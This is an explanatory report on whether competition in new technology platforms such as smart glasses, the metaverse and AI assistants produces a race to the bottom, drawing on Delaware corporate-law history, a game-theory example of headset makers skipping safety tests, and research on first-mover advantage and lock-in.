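# Race to the bottom in new technology platforms: do the strongest or highest-bidding firms set the norms?

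## Platforms, norms and the argument in question

In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its standards because its rivals have done so or might, and all of them end up with lower standards than they would jointly choose. Commentators often apply the idea to new technology platforms. Large companies are competing for early positions in smart glasses, AI assistants and app stores. Many people fear that the winner will have got there by lowering its standards on safety, privacy and ethics, and that everyone else will then have to accept its practices. A race to the top can also happen, in which one firm's higher standard pushes its rivals to match it.

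In this report, a platform is a product on which other people and firms build, trade or communicate, so that its owner's choices bind them. For example, the company that runs an app store decides which apps go on sale and what cut it takes. The OECD's *An Introduction to Online Platforms and Their Role in the Digital Transformation* defines platforms a little more narrowly, as internet services that link two or more groups of users who depend on each other, such as app developers and phone owners.

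A norm is a practice that firms and users expect. For example, most phone owners now expect an app to ask before it uses the camera. Care is the time, money or features a firm gives up to protect its users and third parties. A toy maker takes care when it holds a doll back for three weeks to check that the eyes do not come off. Giving up features counts as much as spending money, so a company also takes care when it leaves face recognition out of its smart glasses and may lose sales as a result.

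Network effects and switching costs help to explain why a platform owner's choices reach further than a toy maker's. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to the first person who installs it but hard to give up once the whole family has joined. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. The OECD's *Competition policy in the digital age* includes in these costs the effort a person has put into a social network profile or a good reputation as a seller.

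Switching costs are real but easy to overstate. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, surveyed phone owners for its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025). Of those who had switched to an iPhone or an Android phone, 35% had some difficulty; Apple pointed out that the other 65% had none. Among people who had not switched, 25% gave the other devices linked to their phone as a reason, but only 6% of those who had switched had trouble reconnecting such devices. People may overestimate the difficulty, or those with the most linked devices may never switch. Half of the iPhone users who had not switched said they were happy with their brand or preferred it, so a low rate of switching does not by itself prove that users feel trapped.

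Finally, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and that the firm does not take into account. If a passenger's smart glasses film a stranger on the bus, the stranger is harmed, but the price of the glasses does not reflect that harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats this as the usual pattern of innovation, in which the benefits tend to be immediate and private and the harms delayed and shared.

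### Four forms of a norm

A norm on a platform can be a default setting, a technical standard, an industry custom or a law. Each binds people in a different way.

A default setting is what a product does until its user changes it. For example, a map app may record where a phone has been unless the owner switches the recording off. Defaults shape behavior because users tend to leave them alone. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets different companies' products work together, as when email sent from one provider opens at another. A firm that ignores the standard makes a product that does not connect to anyone else's. An industry custom is what firms in a trade ordinarily do without legal compulsion, such as paying outsiders who report security holes. A firm that breaks a custom risks its reputation rather than legal punishment.

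The division draws heavily on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) identifies four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called code, meaning the software and hardware that make some actions possible and others impossible. Default settings and technical standards belong to code. Markets also constrain firms, but prices act as pressure on a practice, and the practice must still take one of the division's four forms.

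Lessig also saw that norms in code are unusual because they can be invisible to users. If a guard in a shop wrote down your name and an employee followed you around timing how long you looked at each shelf, you would notice and could shop elsewhere. An online shop can do the same without your noticing. A practice can therefore become the norm without users ever having accepted it, and customers cannot reward a company for care they cannot see.

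A norm can also start as a company's promise and become law. Meta, the owner of Facebook, promised to keep the biometric data of people using its virtual reality headsets inside the headset and delete it after use. In *Who Will Make the Rules for the Metaverse?*, Tom Wheeler (2022), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, welcomed the promise and wanted lawmakers to write it into law, arguing that good early intentions often do not survive later pressure for revenue.

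### Why early choices last

At launch, a designer can easily choose a default and reverse it in the next week's update, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. A few years later, developers may have written their apps around it and advertisers may have built it into their prices. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributed the difficulty of changing a developed technology to growing interdependence, since changing one technology means changing many others. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that people build social practices around a technology, so changing it loses user acceptance as well as costing money. Change also meets political resistance, because the people who profit from an arrangement will defend it.

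The British scholar David Collingridge gave this problem its standard form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and this seldom happens. Early on, when change is easy, nobody knows enough about the harmful consequences to justify it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 governments and makers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution on today's scale or the problem of lead in petrol. Everyone can see these problems today, but by now whole economies depend on the car.

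Genus and Stirling draw attention to a neglected part of Collingridge's work, his view that competition itself makes a technology harder to correct. He thought that once rivals share the same picture of the future, they compete over who can best achieve it and stop exploring alternatives.

Correction also takes time after regulators have found a problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. For example, the CMA opened its investigations of Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in January 2025, when almost every smartphone and tablet in the UK ran on one or the other. In October 2025 it gave both firms "strategic market status", which allows it to impose rules on them. A year later it was still consulting on a rule that would open the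 iPhone's contactless chip to rival digital wallets, and it still had to address Apple's restriction on rival browser engines. In the meantime it had accepted voluntary commitments from both companies on how they review and rank apps.

None of this makes control hopeless, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think it did. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Croy objected that nobody can estimate at the start what this flexibility will cost, just as no one in 1908 could have said what monitoring air pollution would cost. If prediction is as poor as Collingridge claimed, a developer cannot know how much to spend on flexibility.

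The historical record is more encouraging. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma hampers regulators less than its starkest versions imply. Even a very new product usually causes harm in familiar physical ways, such as through exhaust fumes or waste, and regulators can act on those without foreseeing everything about the product. They tend to act late, with millions of polluting cars already on the road, but they do catch up. The article finds control much harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a loosely defined set of capabilities. Privacy on smart glasses and harassment in virtual worlds look like these harder cases.

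### The argument in five premises

The fear about platforms combines these ideas into a single argument, which people tend to make in one breath. Written out, it has five premises:

1. An early position on a new platform is worth far more than a late one.
2. Care costs time or money, and spending it lowers a firm's chance of getting the early position.
3. So firms cut care when they expect their rivals to.
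4. The winner's practice becomes the norm.
5. The winner is the strongest or richest firm, and not the most careful.

If all five hold, competition predictably produces careless norms, even if no executive wants them. "Richest" here includes the highest bidder, meaning whoever pays most for a platform position, a supplier's terms or influence over the rules.

### The metaverse and the chatbots

People often made this argument about the metaverse, a proposed successor to today's internet in which users would meet as avatars through headsets or glasses. In July 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he expected people to start seeing Facebook as a metaverse company, and the firm later renamed itself Meta. It was soon meeting think tanks to discuss standards for the virtual world. Brookings' *The metachallenges of the metaverse*, a commentary published that year, objected that technical standards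 had seldom dealt with technology's effects on behaviour. It also predicted that companies that already held people's data would have the initial advantage.

In *Who will establish metaverse ethics?* (The Jordan Times, 2022), Josh Entsminger, Mark Esposito and Terence Tse urged independent parties to get ahead of industry self-regulation "before it becomes the norm". They used AI ethics as a precedent. Outside researchers had exposed biased systems in the years after 2012, companies had responded with their own toolkits and ethics boards, and confidence in those boards had suffered when firms pushed out internal critics. Microsoft and Roblox were also investing heavily in the metaverse, and the three writers did not expect any one company to control it.

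Wheeler's paper of November 2022 is the fullest statement of the fear. Setting digital norms, he wrote, is "a matter of getting there first". He argued that a few social media companies had moved fast enough to write their own rules of behaviour before the public understood the consequences, and had then used the profits from those rules to lobby against public ones. Zuckerberg had said that there was still some time to work things out. Wheeler replied that companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year. He also cited a Gartner forecast that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026, though he conceded that it might be optimistic. He argued that governments, too, can gain a first-mover advantage in policy, and that the European Union was taking it.

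Wheeler's evidence is mostly one precedent, social media, which he applied to a product that barely existed. His argument also fails to establish a race between firms. In his account and that of Entsminger and colleagues, companies neglect care because it conflicts with a profitable business model. Neither claimed that companies do so because they fear their rivals, and the race Wheeler described is chiefly one against regulators.

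Pressure from rivals became central to the argument when the subject changed to chatbots. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* warned that the need to beat competitors could overwhelm the industry's pledges of responsible deployment, though it was too early to check this forecast. Google and Meta had held back some of their own systems, partly because earlier releases in the industry had gone badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had repeated racist statements in 2016, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a demonstration model for scientists, after three days of criticism. Now Google had reportedly declared a "code red" to ship AI products more aggressively.

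The details in Axios fit the last premise badly, because the less careful firms gained ground but were not the strongest. OpenAI was then small compared with Google, and Axios thought it had moved first because smaller firms had less money and reputation at risk. Among image generators, OpenAI's Dall-E 2 had some built-in safeguards, and Stable Diffusion, a smaller rival with far fewer limits, drew attention away from it.

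### Which premises can fail alone

Only the claim that firms cut care when they expect rivals to do so is meant to follow from other premises. It depends on an early position being valuable and care being a real burden. If a latecomer can win just as easily, firms have little reason to rush. If customers can see care and will pay for it, firms gain nothing by cutting it, however valuable the early position is. The claim can also be false when both premises are true. A firm may want the early position badly and know that testing will delay it by a month, but test anyway because a lawsuit or public scandal would do it more harm.

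Whether the winner's practice becomes the norm is a separate question from how the race went. Firms might race recklessly, but a legislature or a standards body might then write the rules. Or an early lead might be worth little, while the eventual winner still sets the norm. The OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022) notes that Myspace had strong network effects at its peak but still lost to Facebook. Myspace's decline counts against the value of being early, but it doesn't show that Facebook, the later arrival, had no influence over what users came to expect.

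The premise about who wins combines the claim that the winner will be the strongest firm with the claim that it will be careless. A rich firm can afford to test thoroughly and still ship quickly, and an established one has more to lose from a scandal, so the strongest competitor could also be the most careful. Its power to set norms would then spread good practice by the same route that people fear will spread bad practice. If a small, careless firm won instead, the claim about strength would be false, but users would be no better off.

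## What a race to the bottom is

### The competition for company registrations

The term comes from a dispute about where American companies register. A company can register in one state and do all its business in another, so a bakery that operates only in Ohio can be a Delaware company. The state of registration sets the rules governing the relationship between the company's managers and shareholders. It also collects fees, so states have a reason to offer rules that companies like.

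In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis described U.S. states' competition for corporate charters as a race "not of diligence, but of laxity." He was writing in a partial dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a Florida law that charged chain stores higher license fees than independent shops. Brandeis wanted to uphold the law, and he traced how corporations had become so large to explain why Florida might fear them. States had once capped the capital a company could hold. New York's cap was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. Then companies began leaving for New Jersey, which had looser rules, and New York dropped its cap. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modeled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have registered there. New York loosened its law again later that year, but in 1904 the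 seven largest trusts in the country were all New Jersey companies.

Brandeis thought the big industrial states gave up the caps because any company could escape them by registering elsewhere, not because the states had changed their minds. A state that kept its cap therefore protected nobody and lost the fees.

In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described the competition among states for company registrations as a "race for the bottom." Delaware already led that competition. According to Cary's figures, reported in *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000), 40% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange were registered in Delaware, and corporation services brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers decide where a company registers, so Cary argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favored managers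 at shareholders' expense and would match any state that offered managers more. He wanted the federal government to set minimum protections for shareholders.

Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977. He agreed that states compete to please managers but denied that shareholders would suffer. If a state lets managers pay themselves whatever they like, he argued, investors will pay less for shares in companies registered there, so those companies will find it more expensive to raise money. They will lose business to competitors, and their profits and share prices will fall. Eventually an outsider can buy one of them cheaply, replace its managers and register it in a state with better laws. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore avoid the first state, and states that want registrations will have to write laws that investors like.

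Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, points out that Winter did not use the phrase "race to the top" in 1977, though later writers made him its champion. Winter adopted it in 1982, but by 1989 he spoke only of a "leisurely walk" and said he was surer that Cary was wrong than that he himself was right. Ahdieh also separates two competitions that the debate had merged, one among states for managers and one among managers for investors' money. In Winter's argument, any protection for shareholders comes from the competition among managers, because states will supply whatever managers want, good or bad.

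Cary and Winter disagreed less than the two slogans suggest. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, notes that both expected competition to loosen the rules and differed only on whether that was worse. Stricter rules can also be worse. If every town refuses to host a waste plant that the region needs, competition has made the rules too strict. So "bottom" has to mean a bad result, and the absence of a rule doesn't prove that the result is bad.

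### A recent test in Delaware

Delaware has given this old argument a new test. After a judge there threw out Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, Musk moved the company to Texas and urged others to follow. Meta then disclosed that it might leave too. In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the people who control it. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026), the chief justice, who had joined that ruling, was about to give a talk subtitled "Delaware, Texas, Nevada, and Avoiding a Race to the Bottom".

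If the law hurt shareholders, share prices should have fallen when it was announced. Khoo and Tallarita, in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared Delaware companies with others around that date and concluded that the law did hurt shareholders. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they put the average loss at 1.4%, or roughly $700 billion in total. Companies with dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, did about 2.4% worse than the rest. But Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva (2025), in a paper from the consultancy CRA, *Were shareholders harmed by Senate Bill 21's amendments*, found no discernible effect on share values, so the size of the harm remains in dispute.

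If Khoo and Tallarita are right, Winter correctly predicted that investors would mark shares down in response to the looser law, and Cary correctly predicted that Delaware would pass it anyway. The dual-class result suggests that lower share prices didn't stop Delaware because the threat of a takeover, which Winter relied on, is absent when a company's founder holds most of the votes.

### When the competitors are firms

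Winter's correction is weaker when firms compete by taking less care. It depends on investors, who can read Delaware's law and who lose money if it is bad. A person buying a headset can't see whether the maker tested the battery for six weeks or six hours. A stranger whom the headset films on the bus isn't buying anything, so the maker has no sale to lose.

Investors may not help prevent a race to the bottom either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case in Delaware, a shareholder sued Meta's directors for raising the company's value at the expense of the wider economy. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors should count the harm a company does to its investors' other holdings. The court dismissed the claim, noting that if no law makes a firm bear the cost of pollution, "the firm can profit by polluting". Capital markets, which can punish a firm for harming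 its own shareholders, may reward it for harming other people.

In other ways firms have more reason to be careful than states do. A headset maker whose batteries catch fire has to pay for the recall and the lawsuits, while Delaware pays nothing when shareholders of a company incorporated there lose money.

With firms as the competitors, a race to the bottom has four conditions:

- Care is costly.
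- A firm that cuts care gains at its rivals' expense.
- Buyers cannot see the cut, or the harm falls on someone else.
- All the firms would prefer that everyone keep the higher level of care.

The last condition makes the outcome a trap for the firms themselves, as in Swire's example of child labor. In the early twentieth century, northern US states held back from restricting child labor because they feared that factories would move south, where it was still legal. A mill owner in Massachusetts might gladly have stopped hiring children if every other mill had stopped too, but could not afford to stop alone. Congress eventually set a national minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

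### Two headset makers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release headsets into a market worth 100. If both test fully, they release together and get 50 each. If only A skips testing, it releases first and takes 80, which leaves B with 20. An untested headset has a 20% chance of a serious failure, such as a battery that burns people. A failure costs the company 60, so skipping testing costs 12 on average (20% of 60).

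A company that skips alone can expect 80 − 12 = 68. If both skip, they again release together and split the market, but each now risks failure, so each can expect 50 − 12 = 38. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50 / 50 | 20 / 68 |
| **A skips** | 68 / 20 | 38 / 38 |

If B tests, A gets 50 by testing and 68 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 20 by testing and 38 by skipping. Skipping is better by 18 either way, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and get 38 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

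The 18 is what remains of the gain from being early after the cost of skipping. Releasing first instead of together raises a company's share from 50 to 80, a gain of 30. Releasing together instead of last raises it from 20 to 50, also 30. The expected cost of skipping is 12 in both cases. Rushing therefore pays when the gain from being early exceeds the expected private cost. If *E* is the early company's share, *p* the chance of failure and *L* what a failure costs the company, then a company skips testing when

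*E* − 50 > *p* × *L*

Under this rule, skipping can be worthwhile even when the danger is high. With 30 to gain and 60 to lose, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 50%.

Changing one number can also reverse the choice. Suppose most buyers wait for reviews, so that releasing first brings only 55. A company that skips testing alone now expects 55 − 12 = 43, less than the 50 it would get by testing. If its rival skips, testing brings the remaining 45, while skipping as well brings an expected 38. Both companies therefore test. They also test if the early share stays at 80 but a failure costs 200, which raises the expected cost to 40. Skipping then brings 80 − 40 = 40 if the rival tests, against 50 for testing, and 50 − 40 = 10 if the rival skips, against 20 for testing. With the other numbers unchanged, the choice switches to testing when the early share falls below 62 or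 the failure cost rises above 150.

The rule includes only costs that the company itself pays. Say a failure also does 100 worth of harm to people who cannot sue. This doesn't change the companies' payoffs, so they still skip testing. If a new law let those people recover their losses, a failure would cost the company 160. The expected cost would rise to 32, just above the 30 gained by skipping, and both companies would test.

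At the other extreme, suppose outsiders bear all the losses from a failure. Both companies skip testing and get 50 each, the same as if both tested, so they have no reason to agree on a higher standard. The public may be worse off than in any other version of the example, but the fourth condition fails, so this is not a race to the bottom in the strict sense. The distinction matters because companies caught in a race may welcome a rule that binds them all, while companies that push all the losses onto others will probably resist one.

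This simplified example assumes that both companies know all the numbers, that they choose only once, and that buyers gain nothing from having a headset sooner. Published models of racing relax some of these assumptions.

### What it is not

Price competition differs from a race to the bottom because buyers can see a lower price and keep the savings, although in both cases the firms would prefer that everyone held back. If a shop sells the same headset for $50 less, its customers benefit, and if shops agreed to stop cutting prices, they would be running a cartel. A maker that takes $50 off by leaving out the battery tests, without telling anyone, has lowered the price by taking less care. If the box said "battery not tested" and buyers alone bore the risk, they could decide whether the saving was worth it.

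An arms race differs from a race to the bottom in that competitors do more of something costly, not less. Two headset makers may each double their advertising and end up with the same market shares as before. They are in the same kind of trap, since both would prefer to spend less, but no one is less safe as a result. Both races can happen at once, as when a firm cuts its testing budget to pay for ever more advertising.

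The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of something shared. Fishing crews empty a lake because each keeps its whole catch while all of them share the loss of fish. A crew can gain from fishing more without beating another crew, whereas the headset maker that skips testing gains by taking buyers from its rival. A race to the bottom can still damage something shared. If one headset catches fire and puts people off all headsets, the careful maker loses sales too.

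A monopolist can neglect its customers without a race. A town's only internet provider may leave callers on hold for an hour because they have nobody else to call. We can tell neglect from a race by asking what would happen if the rivals disappeared. In the headset example, a company with the whole market would get 100 by testing and expect 88 by skipping, so it would test. Competition makes it skip testing. The internet provider has no rivals to remove, and a new rival might well improve its service. Much of the worry about the metaverse concerned this kind of neglect.

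### Hard cases

Suppose a headset maker drops a test because a rival has released its product first. The test repeats one the battery supplier has already done, and no headset has ever failed it. Users lose nothing, and the makers have no reason to wish that everyone still ran the test. In Swire's terms, this is laxity without undesirability. But it is often hard to know that a test is useless. Every headset may pass because the engineers know the test is coming. Cary and Winter had the same difficulty with shareholder protections. Winter thought investors might willingly give some up in the hope of higher returns, while Cary saw losing them as the harm itself.

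A firm may also relax a rule because the evidence has changed. Suppose a headset maker limits children to 20 minutes a day for fear of eye strain, and good studies then find no strain after an hour. Raising the limit would not be a race to the bottom, even if rivals raised theirs first. In his account of New York, Brandeis asked whether the states had come to think the caps were wrong or only that they were futile, and a similar question may help in judging a firm. A firm that has changed its mind should be able to point to the studies, and should be willing to lower the limit again if later ones find harm. Motives can be mixed, though, because a firm under pressure from a rival may look for reassuring studies and stop at the first one.

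The excuse is harder to judge, because a firm in a real race would also say "our rivals would do it anyway." The headset example shows one way to check. If a company gains only 5 by being early and loses 12 by skipping, but skips anyway and blames its rival, it is either mistaken or making excuses.

Loewenstein found such claims weak in the competition for registrations. A New Jersey committee had argued that strict company law would "drive corporations out of the state", but he pointed out that companies choose where to operate based on labor, taxes and markets. He had served on a Colorado committee that proposed a new company code in 1993. The legislature heard arguments about competition, but nothing indicated that Colorado businesses were registering elsewhere because of the old code. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, went further and concluded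 that no state except Delaware was making a serious effort to attract companies. Texas and Nevada are trying now, so that conclusion is out of date, but states may have barely competed during the decades when scholars argued over whether competition was improving or weakening company law.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether the threat to leave was real. The mass departure that Delaware feared in 2025 did not happen, though Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) lists Coinbase, Dropbox and Tripadvisor among the companies that left. Supporters of the new law say it kept the other companies in the state, while opponents say those companies were never going to leave.

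A false belief can start a race to the bottom. If both headset makers think that being early brings 80 when it brings only 55, both will skip testing and expect 38, and each will sincerely blame the other. The best way to correct such a belief is for someone to keep the higher standard and see what happens. Delaware did this when it banned bylaws that could make shareholders pay a company's legal costs if they sued it and lost. Critics predicted that many companies would leave the state, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* reports that companies did not leave in significant numbers, and that firms across the country stopped adopting such bylaws, even in states that had not banned them.

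## First-mover advantage: how being early pays and whether it lasts

In the headset example, a company skipped testing only if releasing first would bring it more than 62% of the market. Real companies have often assumed that being first would bring them at least that much. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants told firms to enter new markets first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Researchers have since found that being early helps under some conditions, but that the first firm usually doesn't end up leading the market.

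### Where an early lead comes from

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, then both at Stanford, popularised the term "first-mover advantage" in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of earlier research. They named three sources of advantage.

The first firm may get a technical lead, because it can patent its inventions and learns to make the product more cheaply as it makes more of it. It may also take scarce assets before anyone else wants them. For example, the first coffee chain in a town might rent the corner by the station. By the time a rival appears, the first firm's customers may face switching costs.

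Lieberman was cautious about all of these in his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010). Rivals can overtake a technical leader where technology changes quickly, and he thought taking scarce assets early seldom brings a large advantage in practice. He added network effects as a fourth source, but they help a particular firm only if its rivals' products cannot connect to its own. Fax machines have network effects, but a fax machine can connect to any other maker's, so the first maker can't keep the benefit to itself.

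*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two feedback loops in AI. In the data loop, users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users, who supply more data. In the intelligence loop, a developer uses its best model to help build the next one, so the company with the best model also improves fastest. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code.

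Only the data loop requires an early release. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because the model had found so many security holes in software. A company can still use a withheld model for its own research, so the intelligence loop is a reason to build a model quickly, but not to release it quickly.

Choi and colleagues also count the rising cost of the best models as a source of first-mover advantage, because a market of a given size can support fewer companies that make them as the cost rises. That looks more like an advantage of being rich, since a wealthy latecomer can pay for computing power that a poor pioneer can't.

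### How a chance lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how a small lead can decide a market. In his model, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Each buyer picks whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it.

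Suppose the technologies are two headsets, A and B. A gamer values A at 10 and B at 5, while an office worker values A at 5 and B at 10. Each sale of A or B adds 2 to that headset's value for every later buyer, because developers write more apps for it. The table covers the first six buyers.

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gamer | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
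| 2. Office worker | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3. Gamer | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4. Gamer | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5. Gamer | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6. Office worker | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |

The sixth buyer prefers B but buys A, because A's lead of three sales now outweighs that preference. Every later buyer also buys A, an outcome economists call lock-in, so after 100 buyers A has sold 99 headsets and B has sold one.

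The order in which buyers arrive can change which headset wins. If three gamers arrive before three office workers, headset A leads by three before any office worker buys, and all six buy A. If the office workers arrive first, all six buy B. If the two types alternate, each headset sells three and either could still win.

With these numbers, each headset has a 50% chance of winning when sales are level. A lead of one sale raises that chance to 67%, a lead of two raises it to 83%, and a lead of three guarantees a win. It takes nine buyers on average to decide the winner when sales start level. A company that sold three headsets before its rival launched would already have won.

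The worse product can win. Suppose each sale added 3 to B's value but still only 2 to A's. If the first three buyers are gamers, B never sells a headset. After 100 sales of A, an office worker gets 205 from it. The same worker would have got 310 from B after 100 sales of B, but with no earlier buyers B is worth only 10, so nobody wants to be the first to buy it.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. In a real market, a firm that owned B could cut its price. When A leads by three sales to none, an office worker prefers A by only 1, so a discount of 2 would win the sale for B. When A leads by 100 sales to none, the discount would have to exceed 195. Because the required discount grows with A's lead, companies have a reason to spend heavily at the start, which favors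 those that can afford losses.

Lock-in can also fail. Arthur noted that two technologies can share the market if the gains from further adoption run out. This matters for AI because economists disagree about how long extra user data keeps improving a model. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data loop is weaker when learning soon levels off or when rivals can get similar data.

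### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes began developing in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs that avoided jamming were appearing.

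David argued that touch typing then made QWERTY the standard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists already knew the layout. Relearning was expensive for typists, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY. He concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the later Dvorak layout supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

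Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason, makes the same case for a general audience and criticizes the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, who became 75% faster, and gave 18 others more practice on QWERTY, who became 28% faster. But it measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment.

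A more careful government study in the 1950s found evidence against switching to Dvorak. Ten typists retraining on Dvorak needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced serious competition. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 reported many typing contests, and users of other keyboards won some of them.

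Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about QWERTY's quality. But if QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, typists had no strong reason to leave it, so its survival is little evidence for or against lock-in. Railway gauges are a clearer case. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favored another.

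The keyboard story also shows that a practice can become permanent without giving its first seller a lasting advantage. Between 1895 and 1905, Remington's main rivals began offering QWERTY on their own machines, so buyers no longer needed a Remington to get what had become the standard layout.

### What happened to the pioneers

The old advice to be first rested largely on surveys of companies. In one large database, market pioneers held about 30% of their markets, early followers 19% and late entrants 13%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*. But the surveys were seriously flawed because they included only companies that still existed.

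Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for the companies that had disappeared. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from soap to personal computers, using books and magazine articles written as close as possible to the events. They counted a firm as the pioneer only if it was the first to sell the product. In the 36 categories where they could identify the pioneer and measure its performance, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale in that category. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only 11% of them still led their markets.

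Much of the gap between 30% and 10% comes from leaving out pioneers that failed. The surviving pioneers in the study held 19% of the market on average, which is the figure a survey of survivors alone would produce. Including the failed pioneers, which held nothing, lowers the average to 10%.

Faulty memory probably explains much of the rest. In the big survey database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, which an earlier study had named as the first light beer. Once a pioneer has vanished, a successful later entrant can easily come to believe it was first.

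The firms that did well tended to enter later. Golder and Tellis defined "early leaders" as the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These firms had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in categories that began after the Second World War. Only 8% had failed, and 53% still led. The comparison with pioneers is biased in their favour, because early leaders were selected for already having the largest share, while pioneers were selected only for entering first. Still, it suggests that market leadership lasts longer than the advantage of being first. A later study of 125 categories between 1921 and 2010, which ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership* summarises, found that brands which lost the lead almost never regained it.

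The technology markets in Golder and Tellis's sample offer little evidence that pioneers do better on platforms than in markets without network effects, such as soap and light beer. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM overtook it after entering in 1981. Magnavox was first in video games, but Nintendo led by the time of the study. Bell kept the telephone market, but had to pay Western Union 20% of its revenues for 17 years to settle a patent dispute.

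Latecomers won even in Arthur's favorite modern examples of lock-in. *Increasing Returns*, a Santa Fe Institute page on his work, cites Facebook's win over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista. Network effects protect whichever firm gets far enough ahead, even if it wasn't first. They can also make pioneering riskier, as UCLA Anderson Review points out, because nobody yet knows what users will want from a new kind of platform and a wrong guess is hard to change.

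Pioneers seem to do best where both the market and the technology change slowly. Suarez and Lanzolla concluded this in 2005, and a 2016 study of European mobile networks supports it. Firms that pioneered second-generation mobile technology lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

### ChatGPT's head start

AI assistants are a hard test for the idea of a lasting lead, because the technology changes so quickly. Whether ChatGPT was first depends on how one defines the market. It was not the first chatbot, since Microsoft's Tay came six years earlier, but it has a better claim to being the first general assistant for the public. Lieberman's entry warns that such disagreements make it easy to classify the same firm as a pioneer or a follower.

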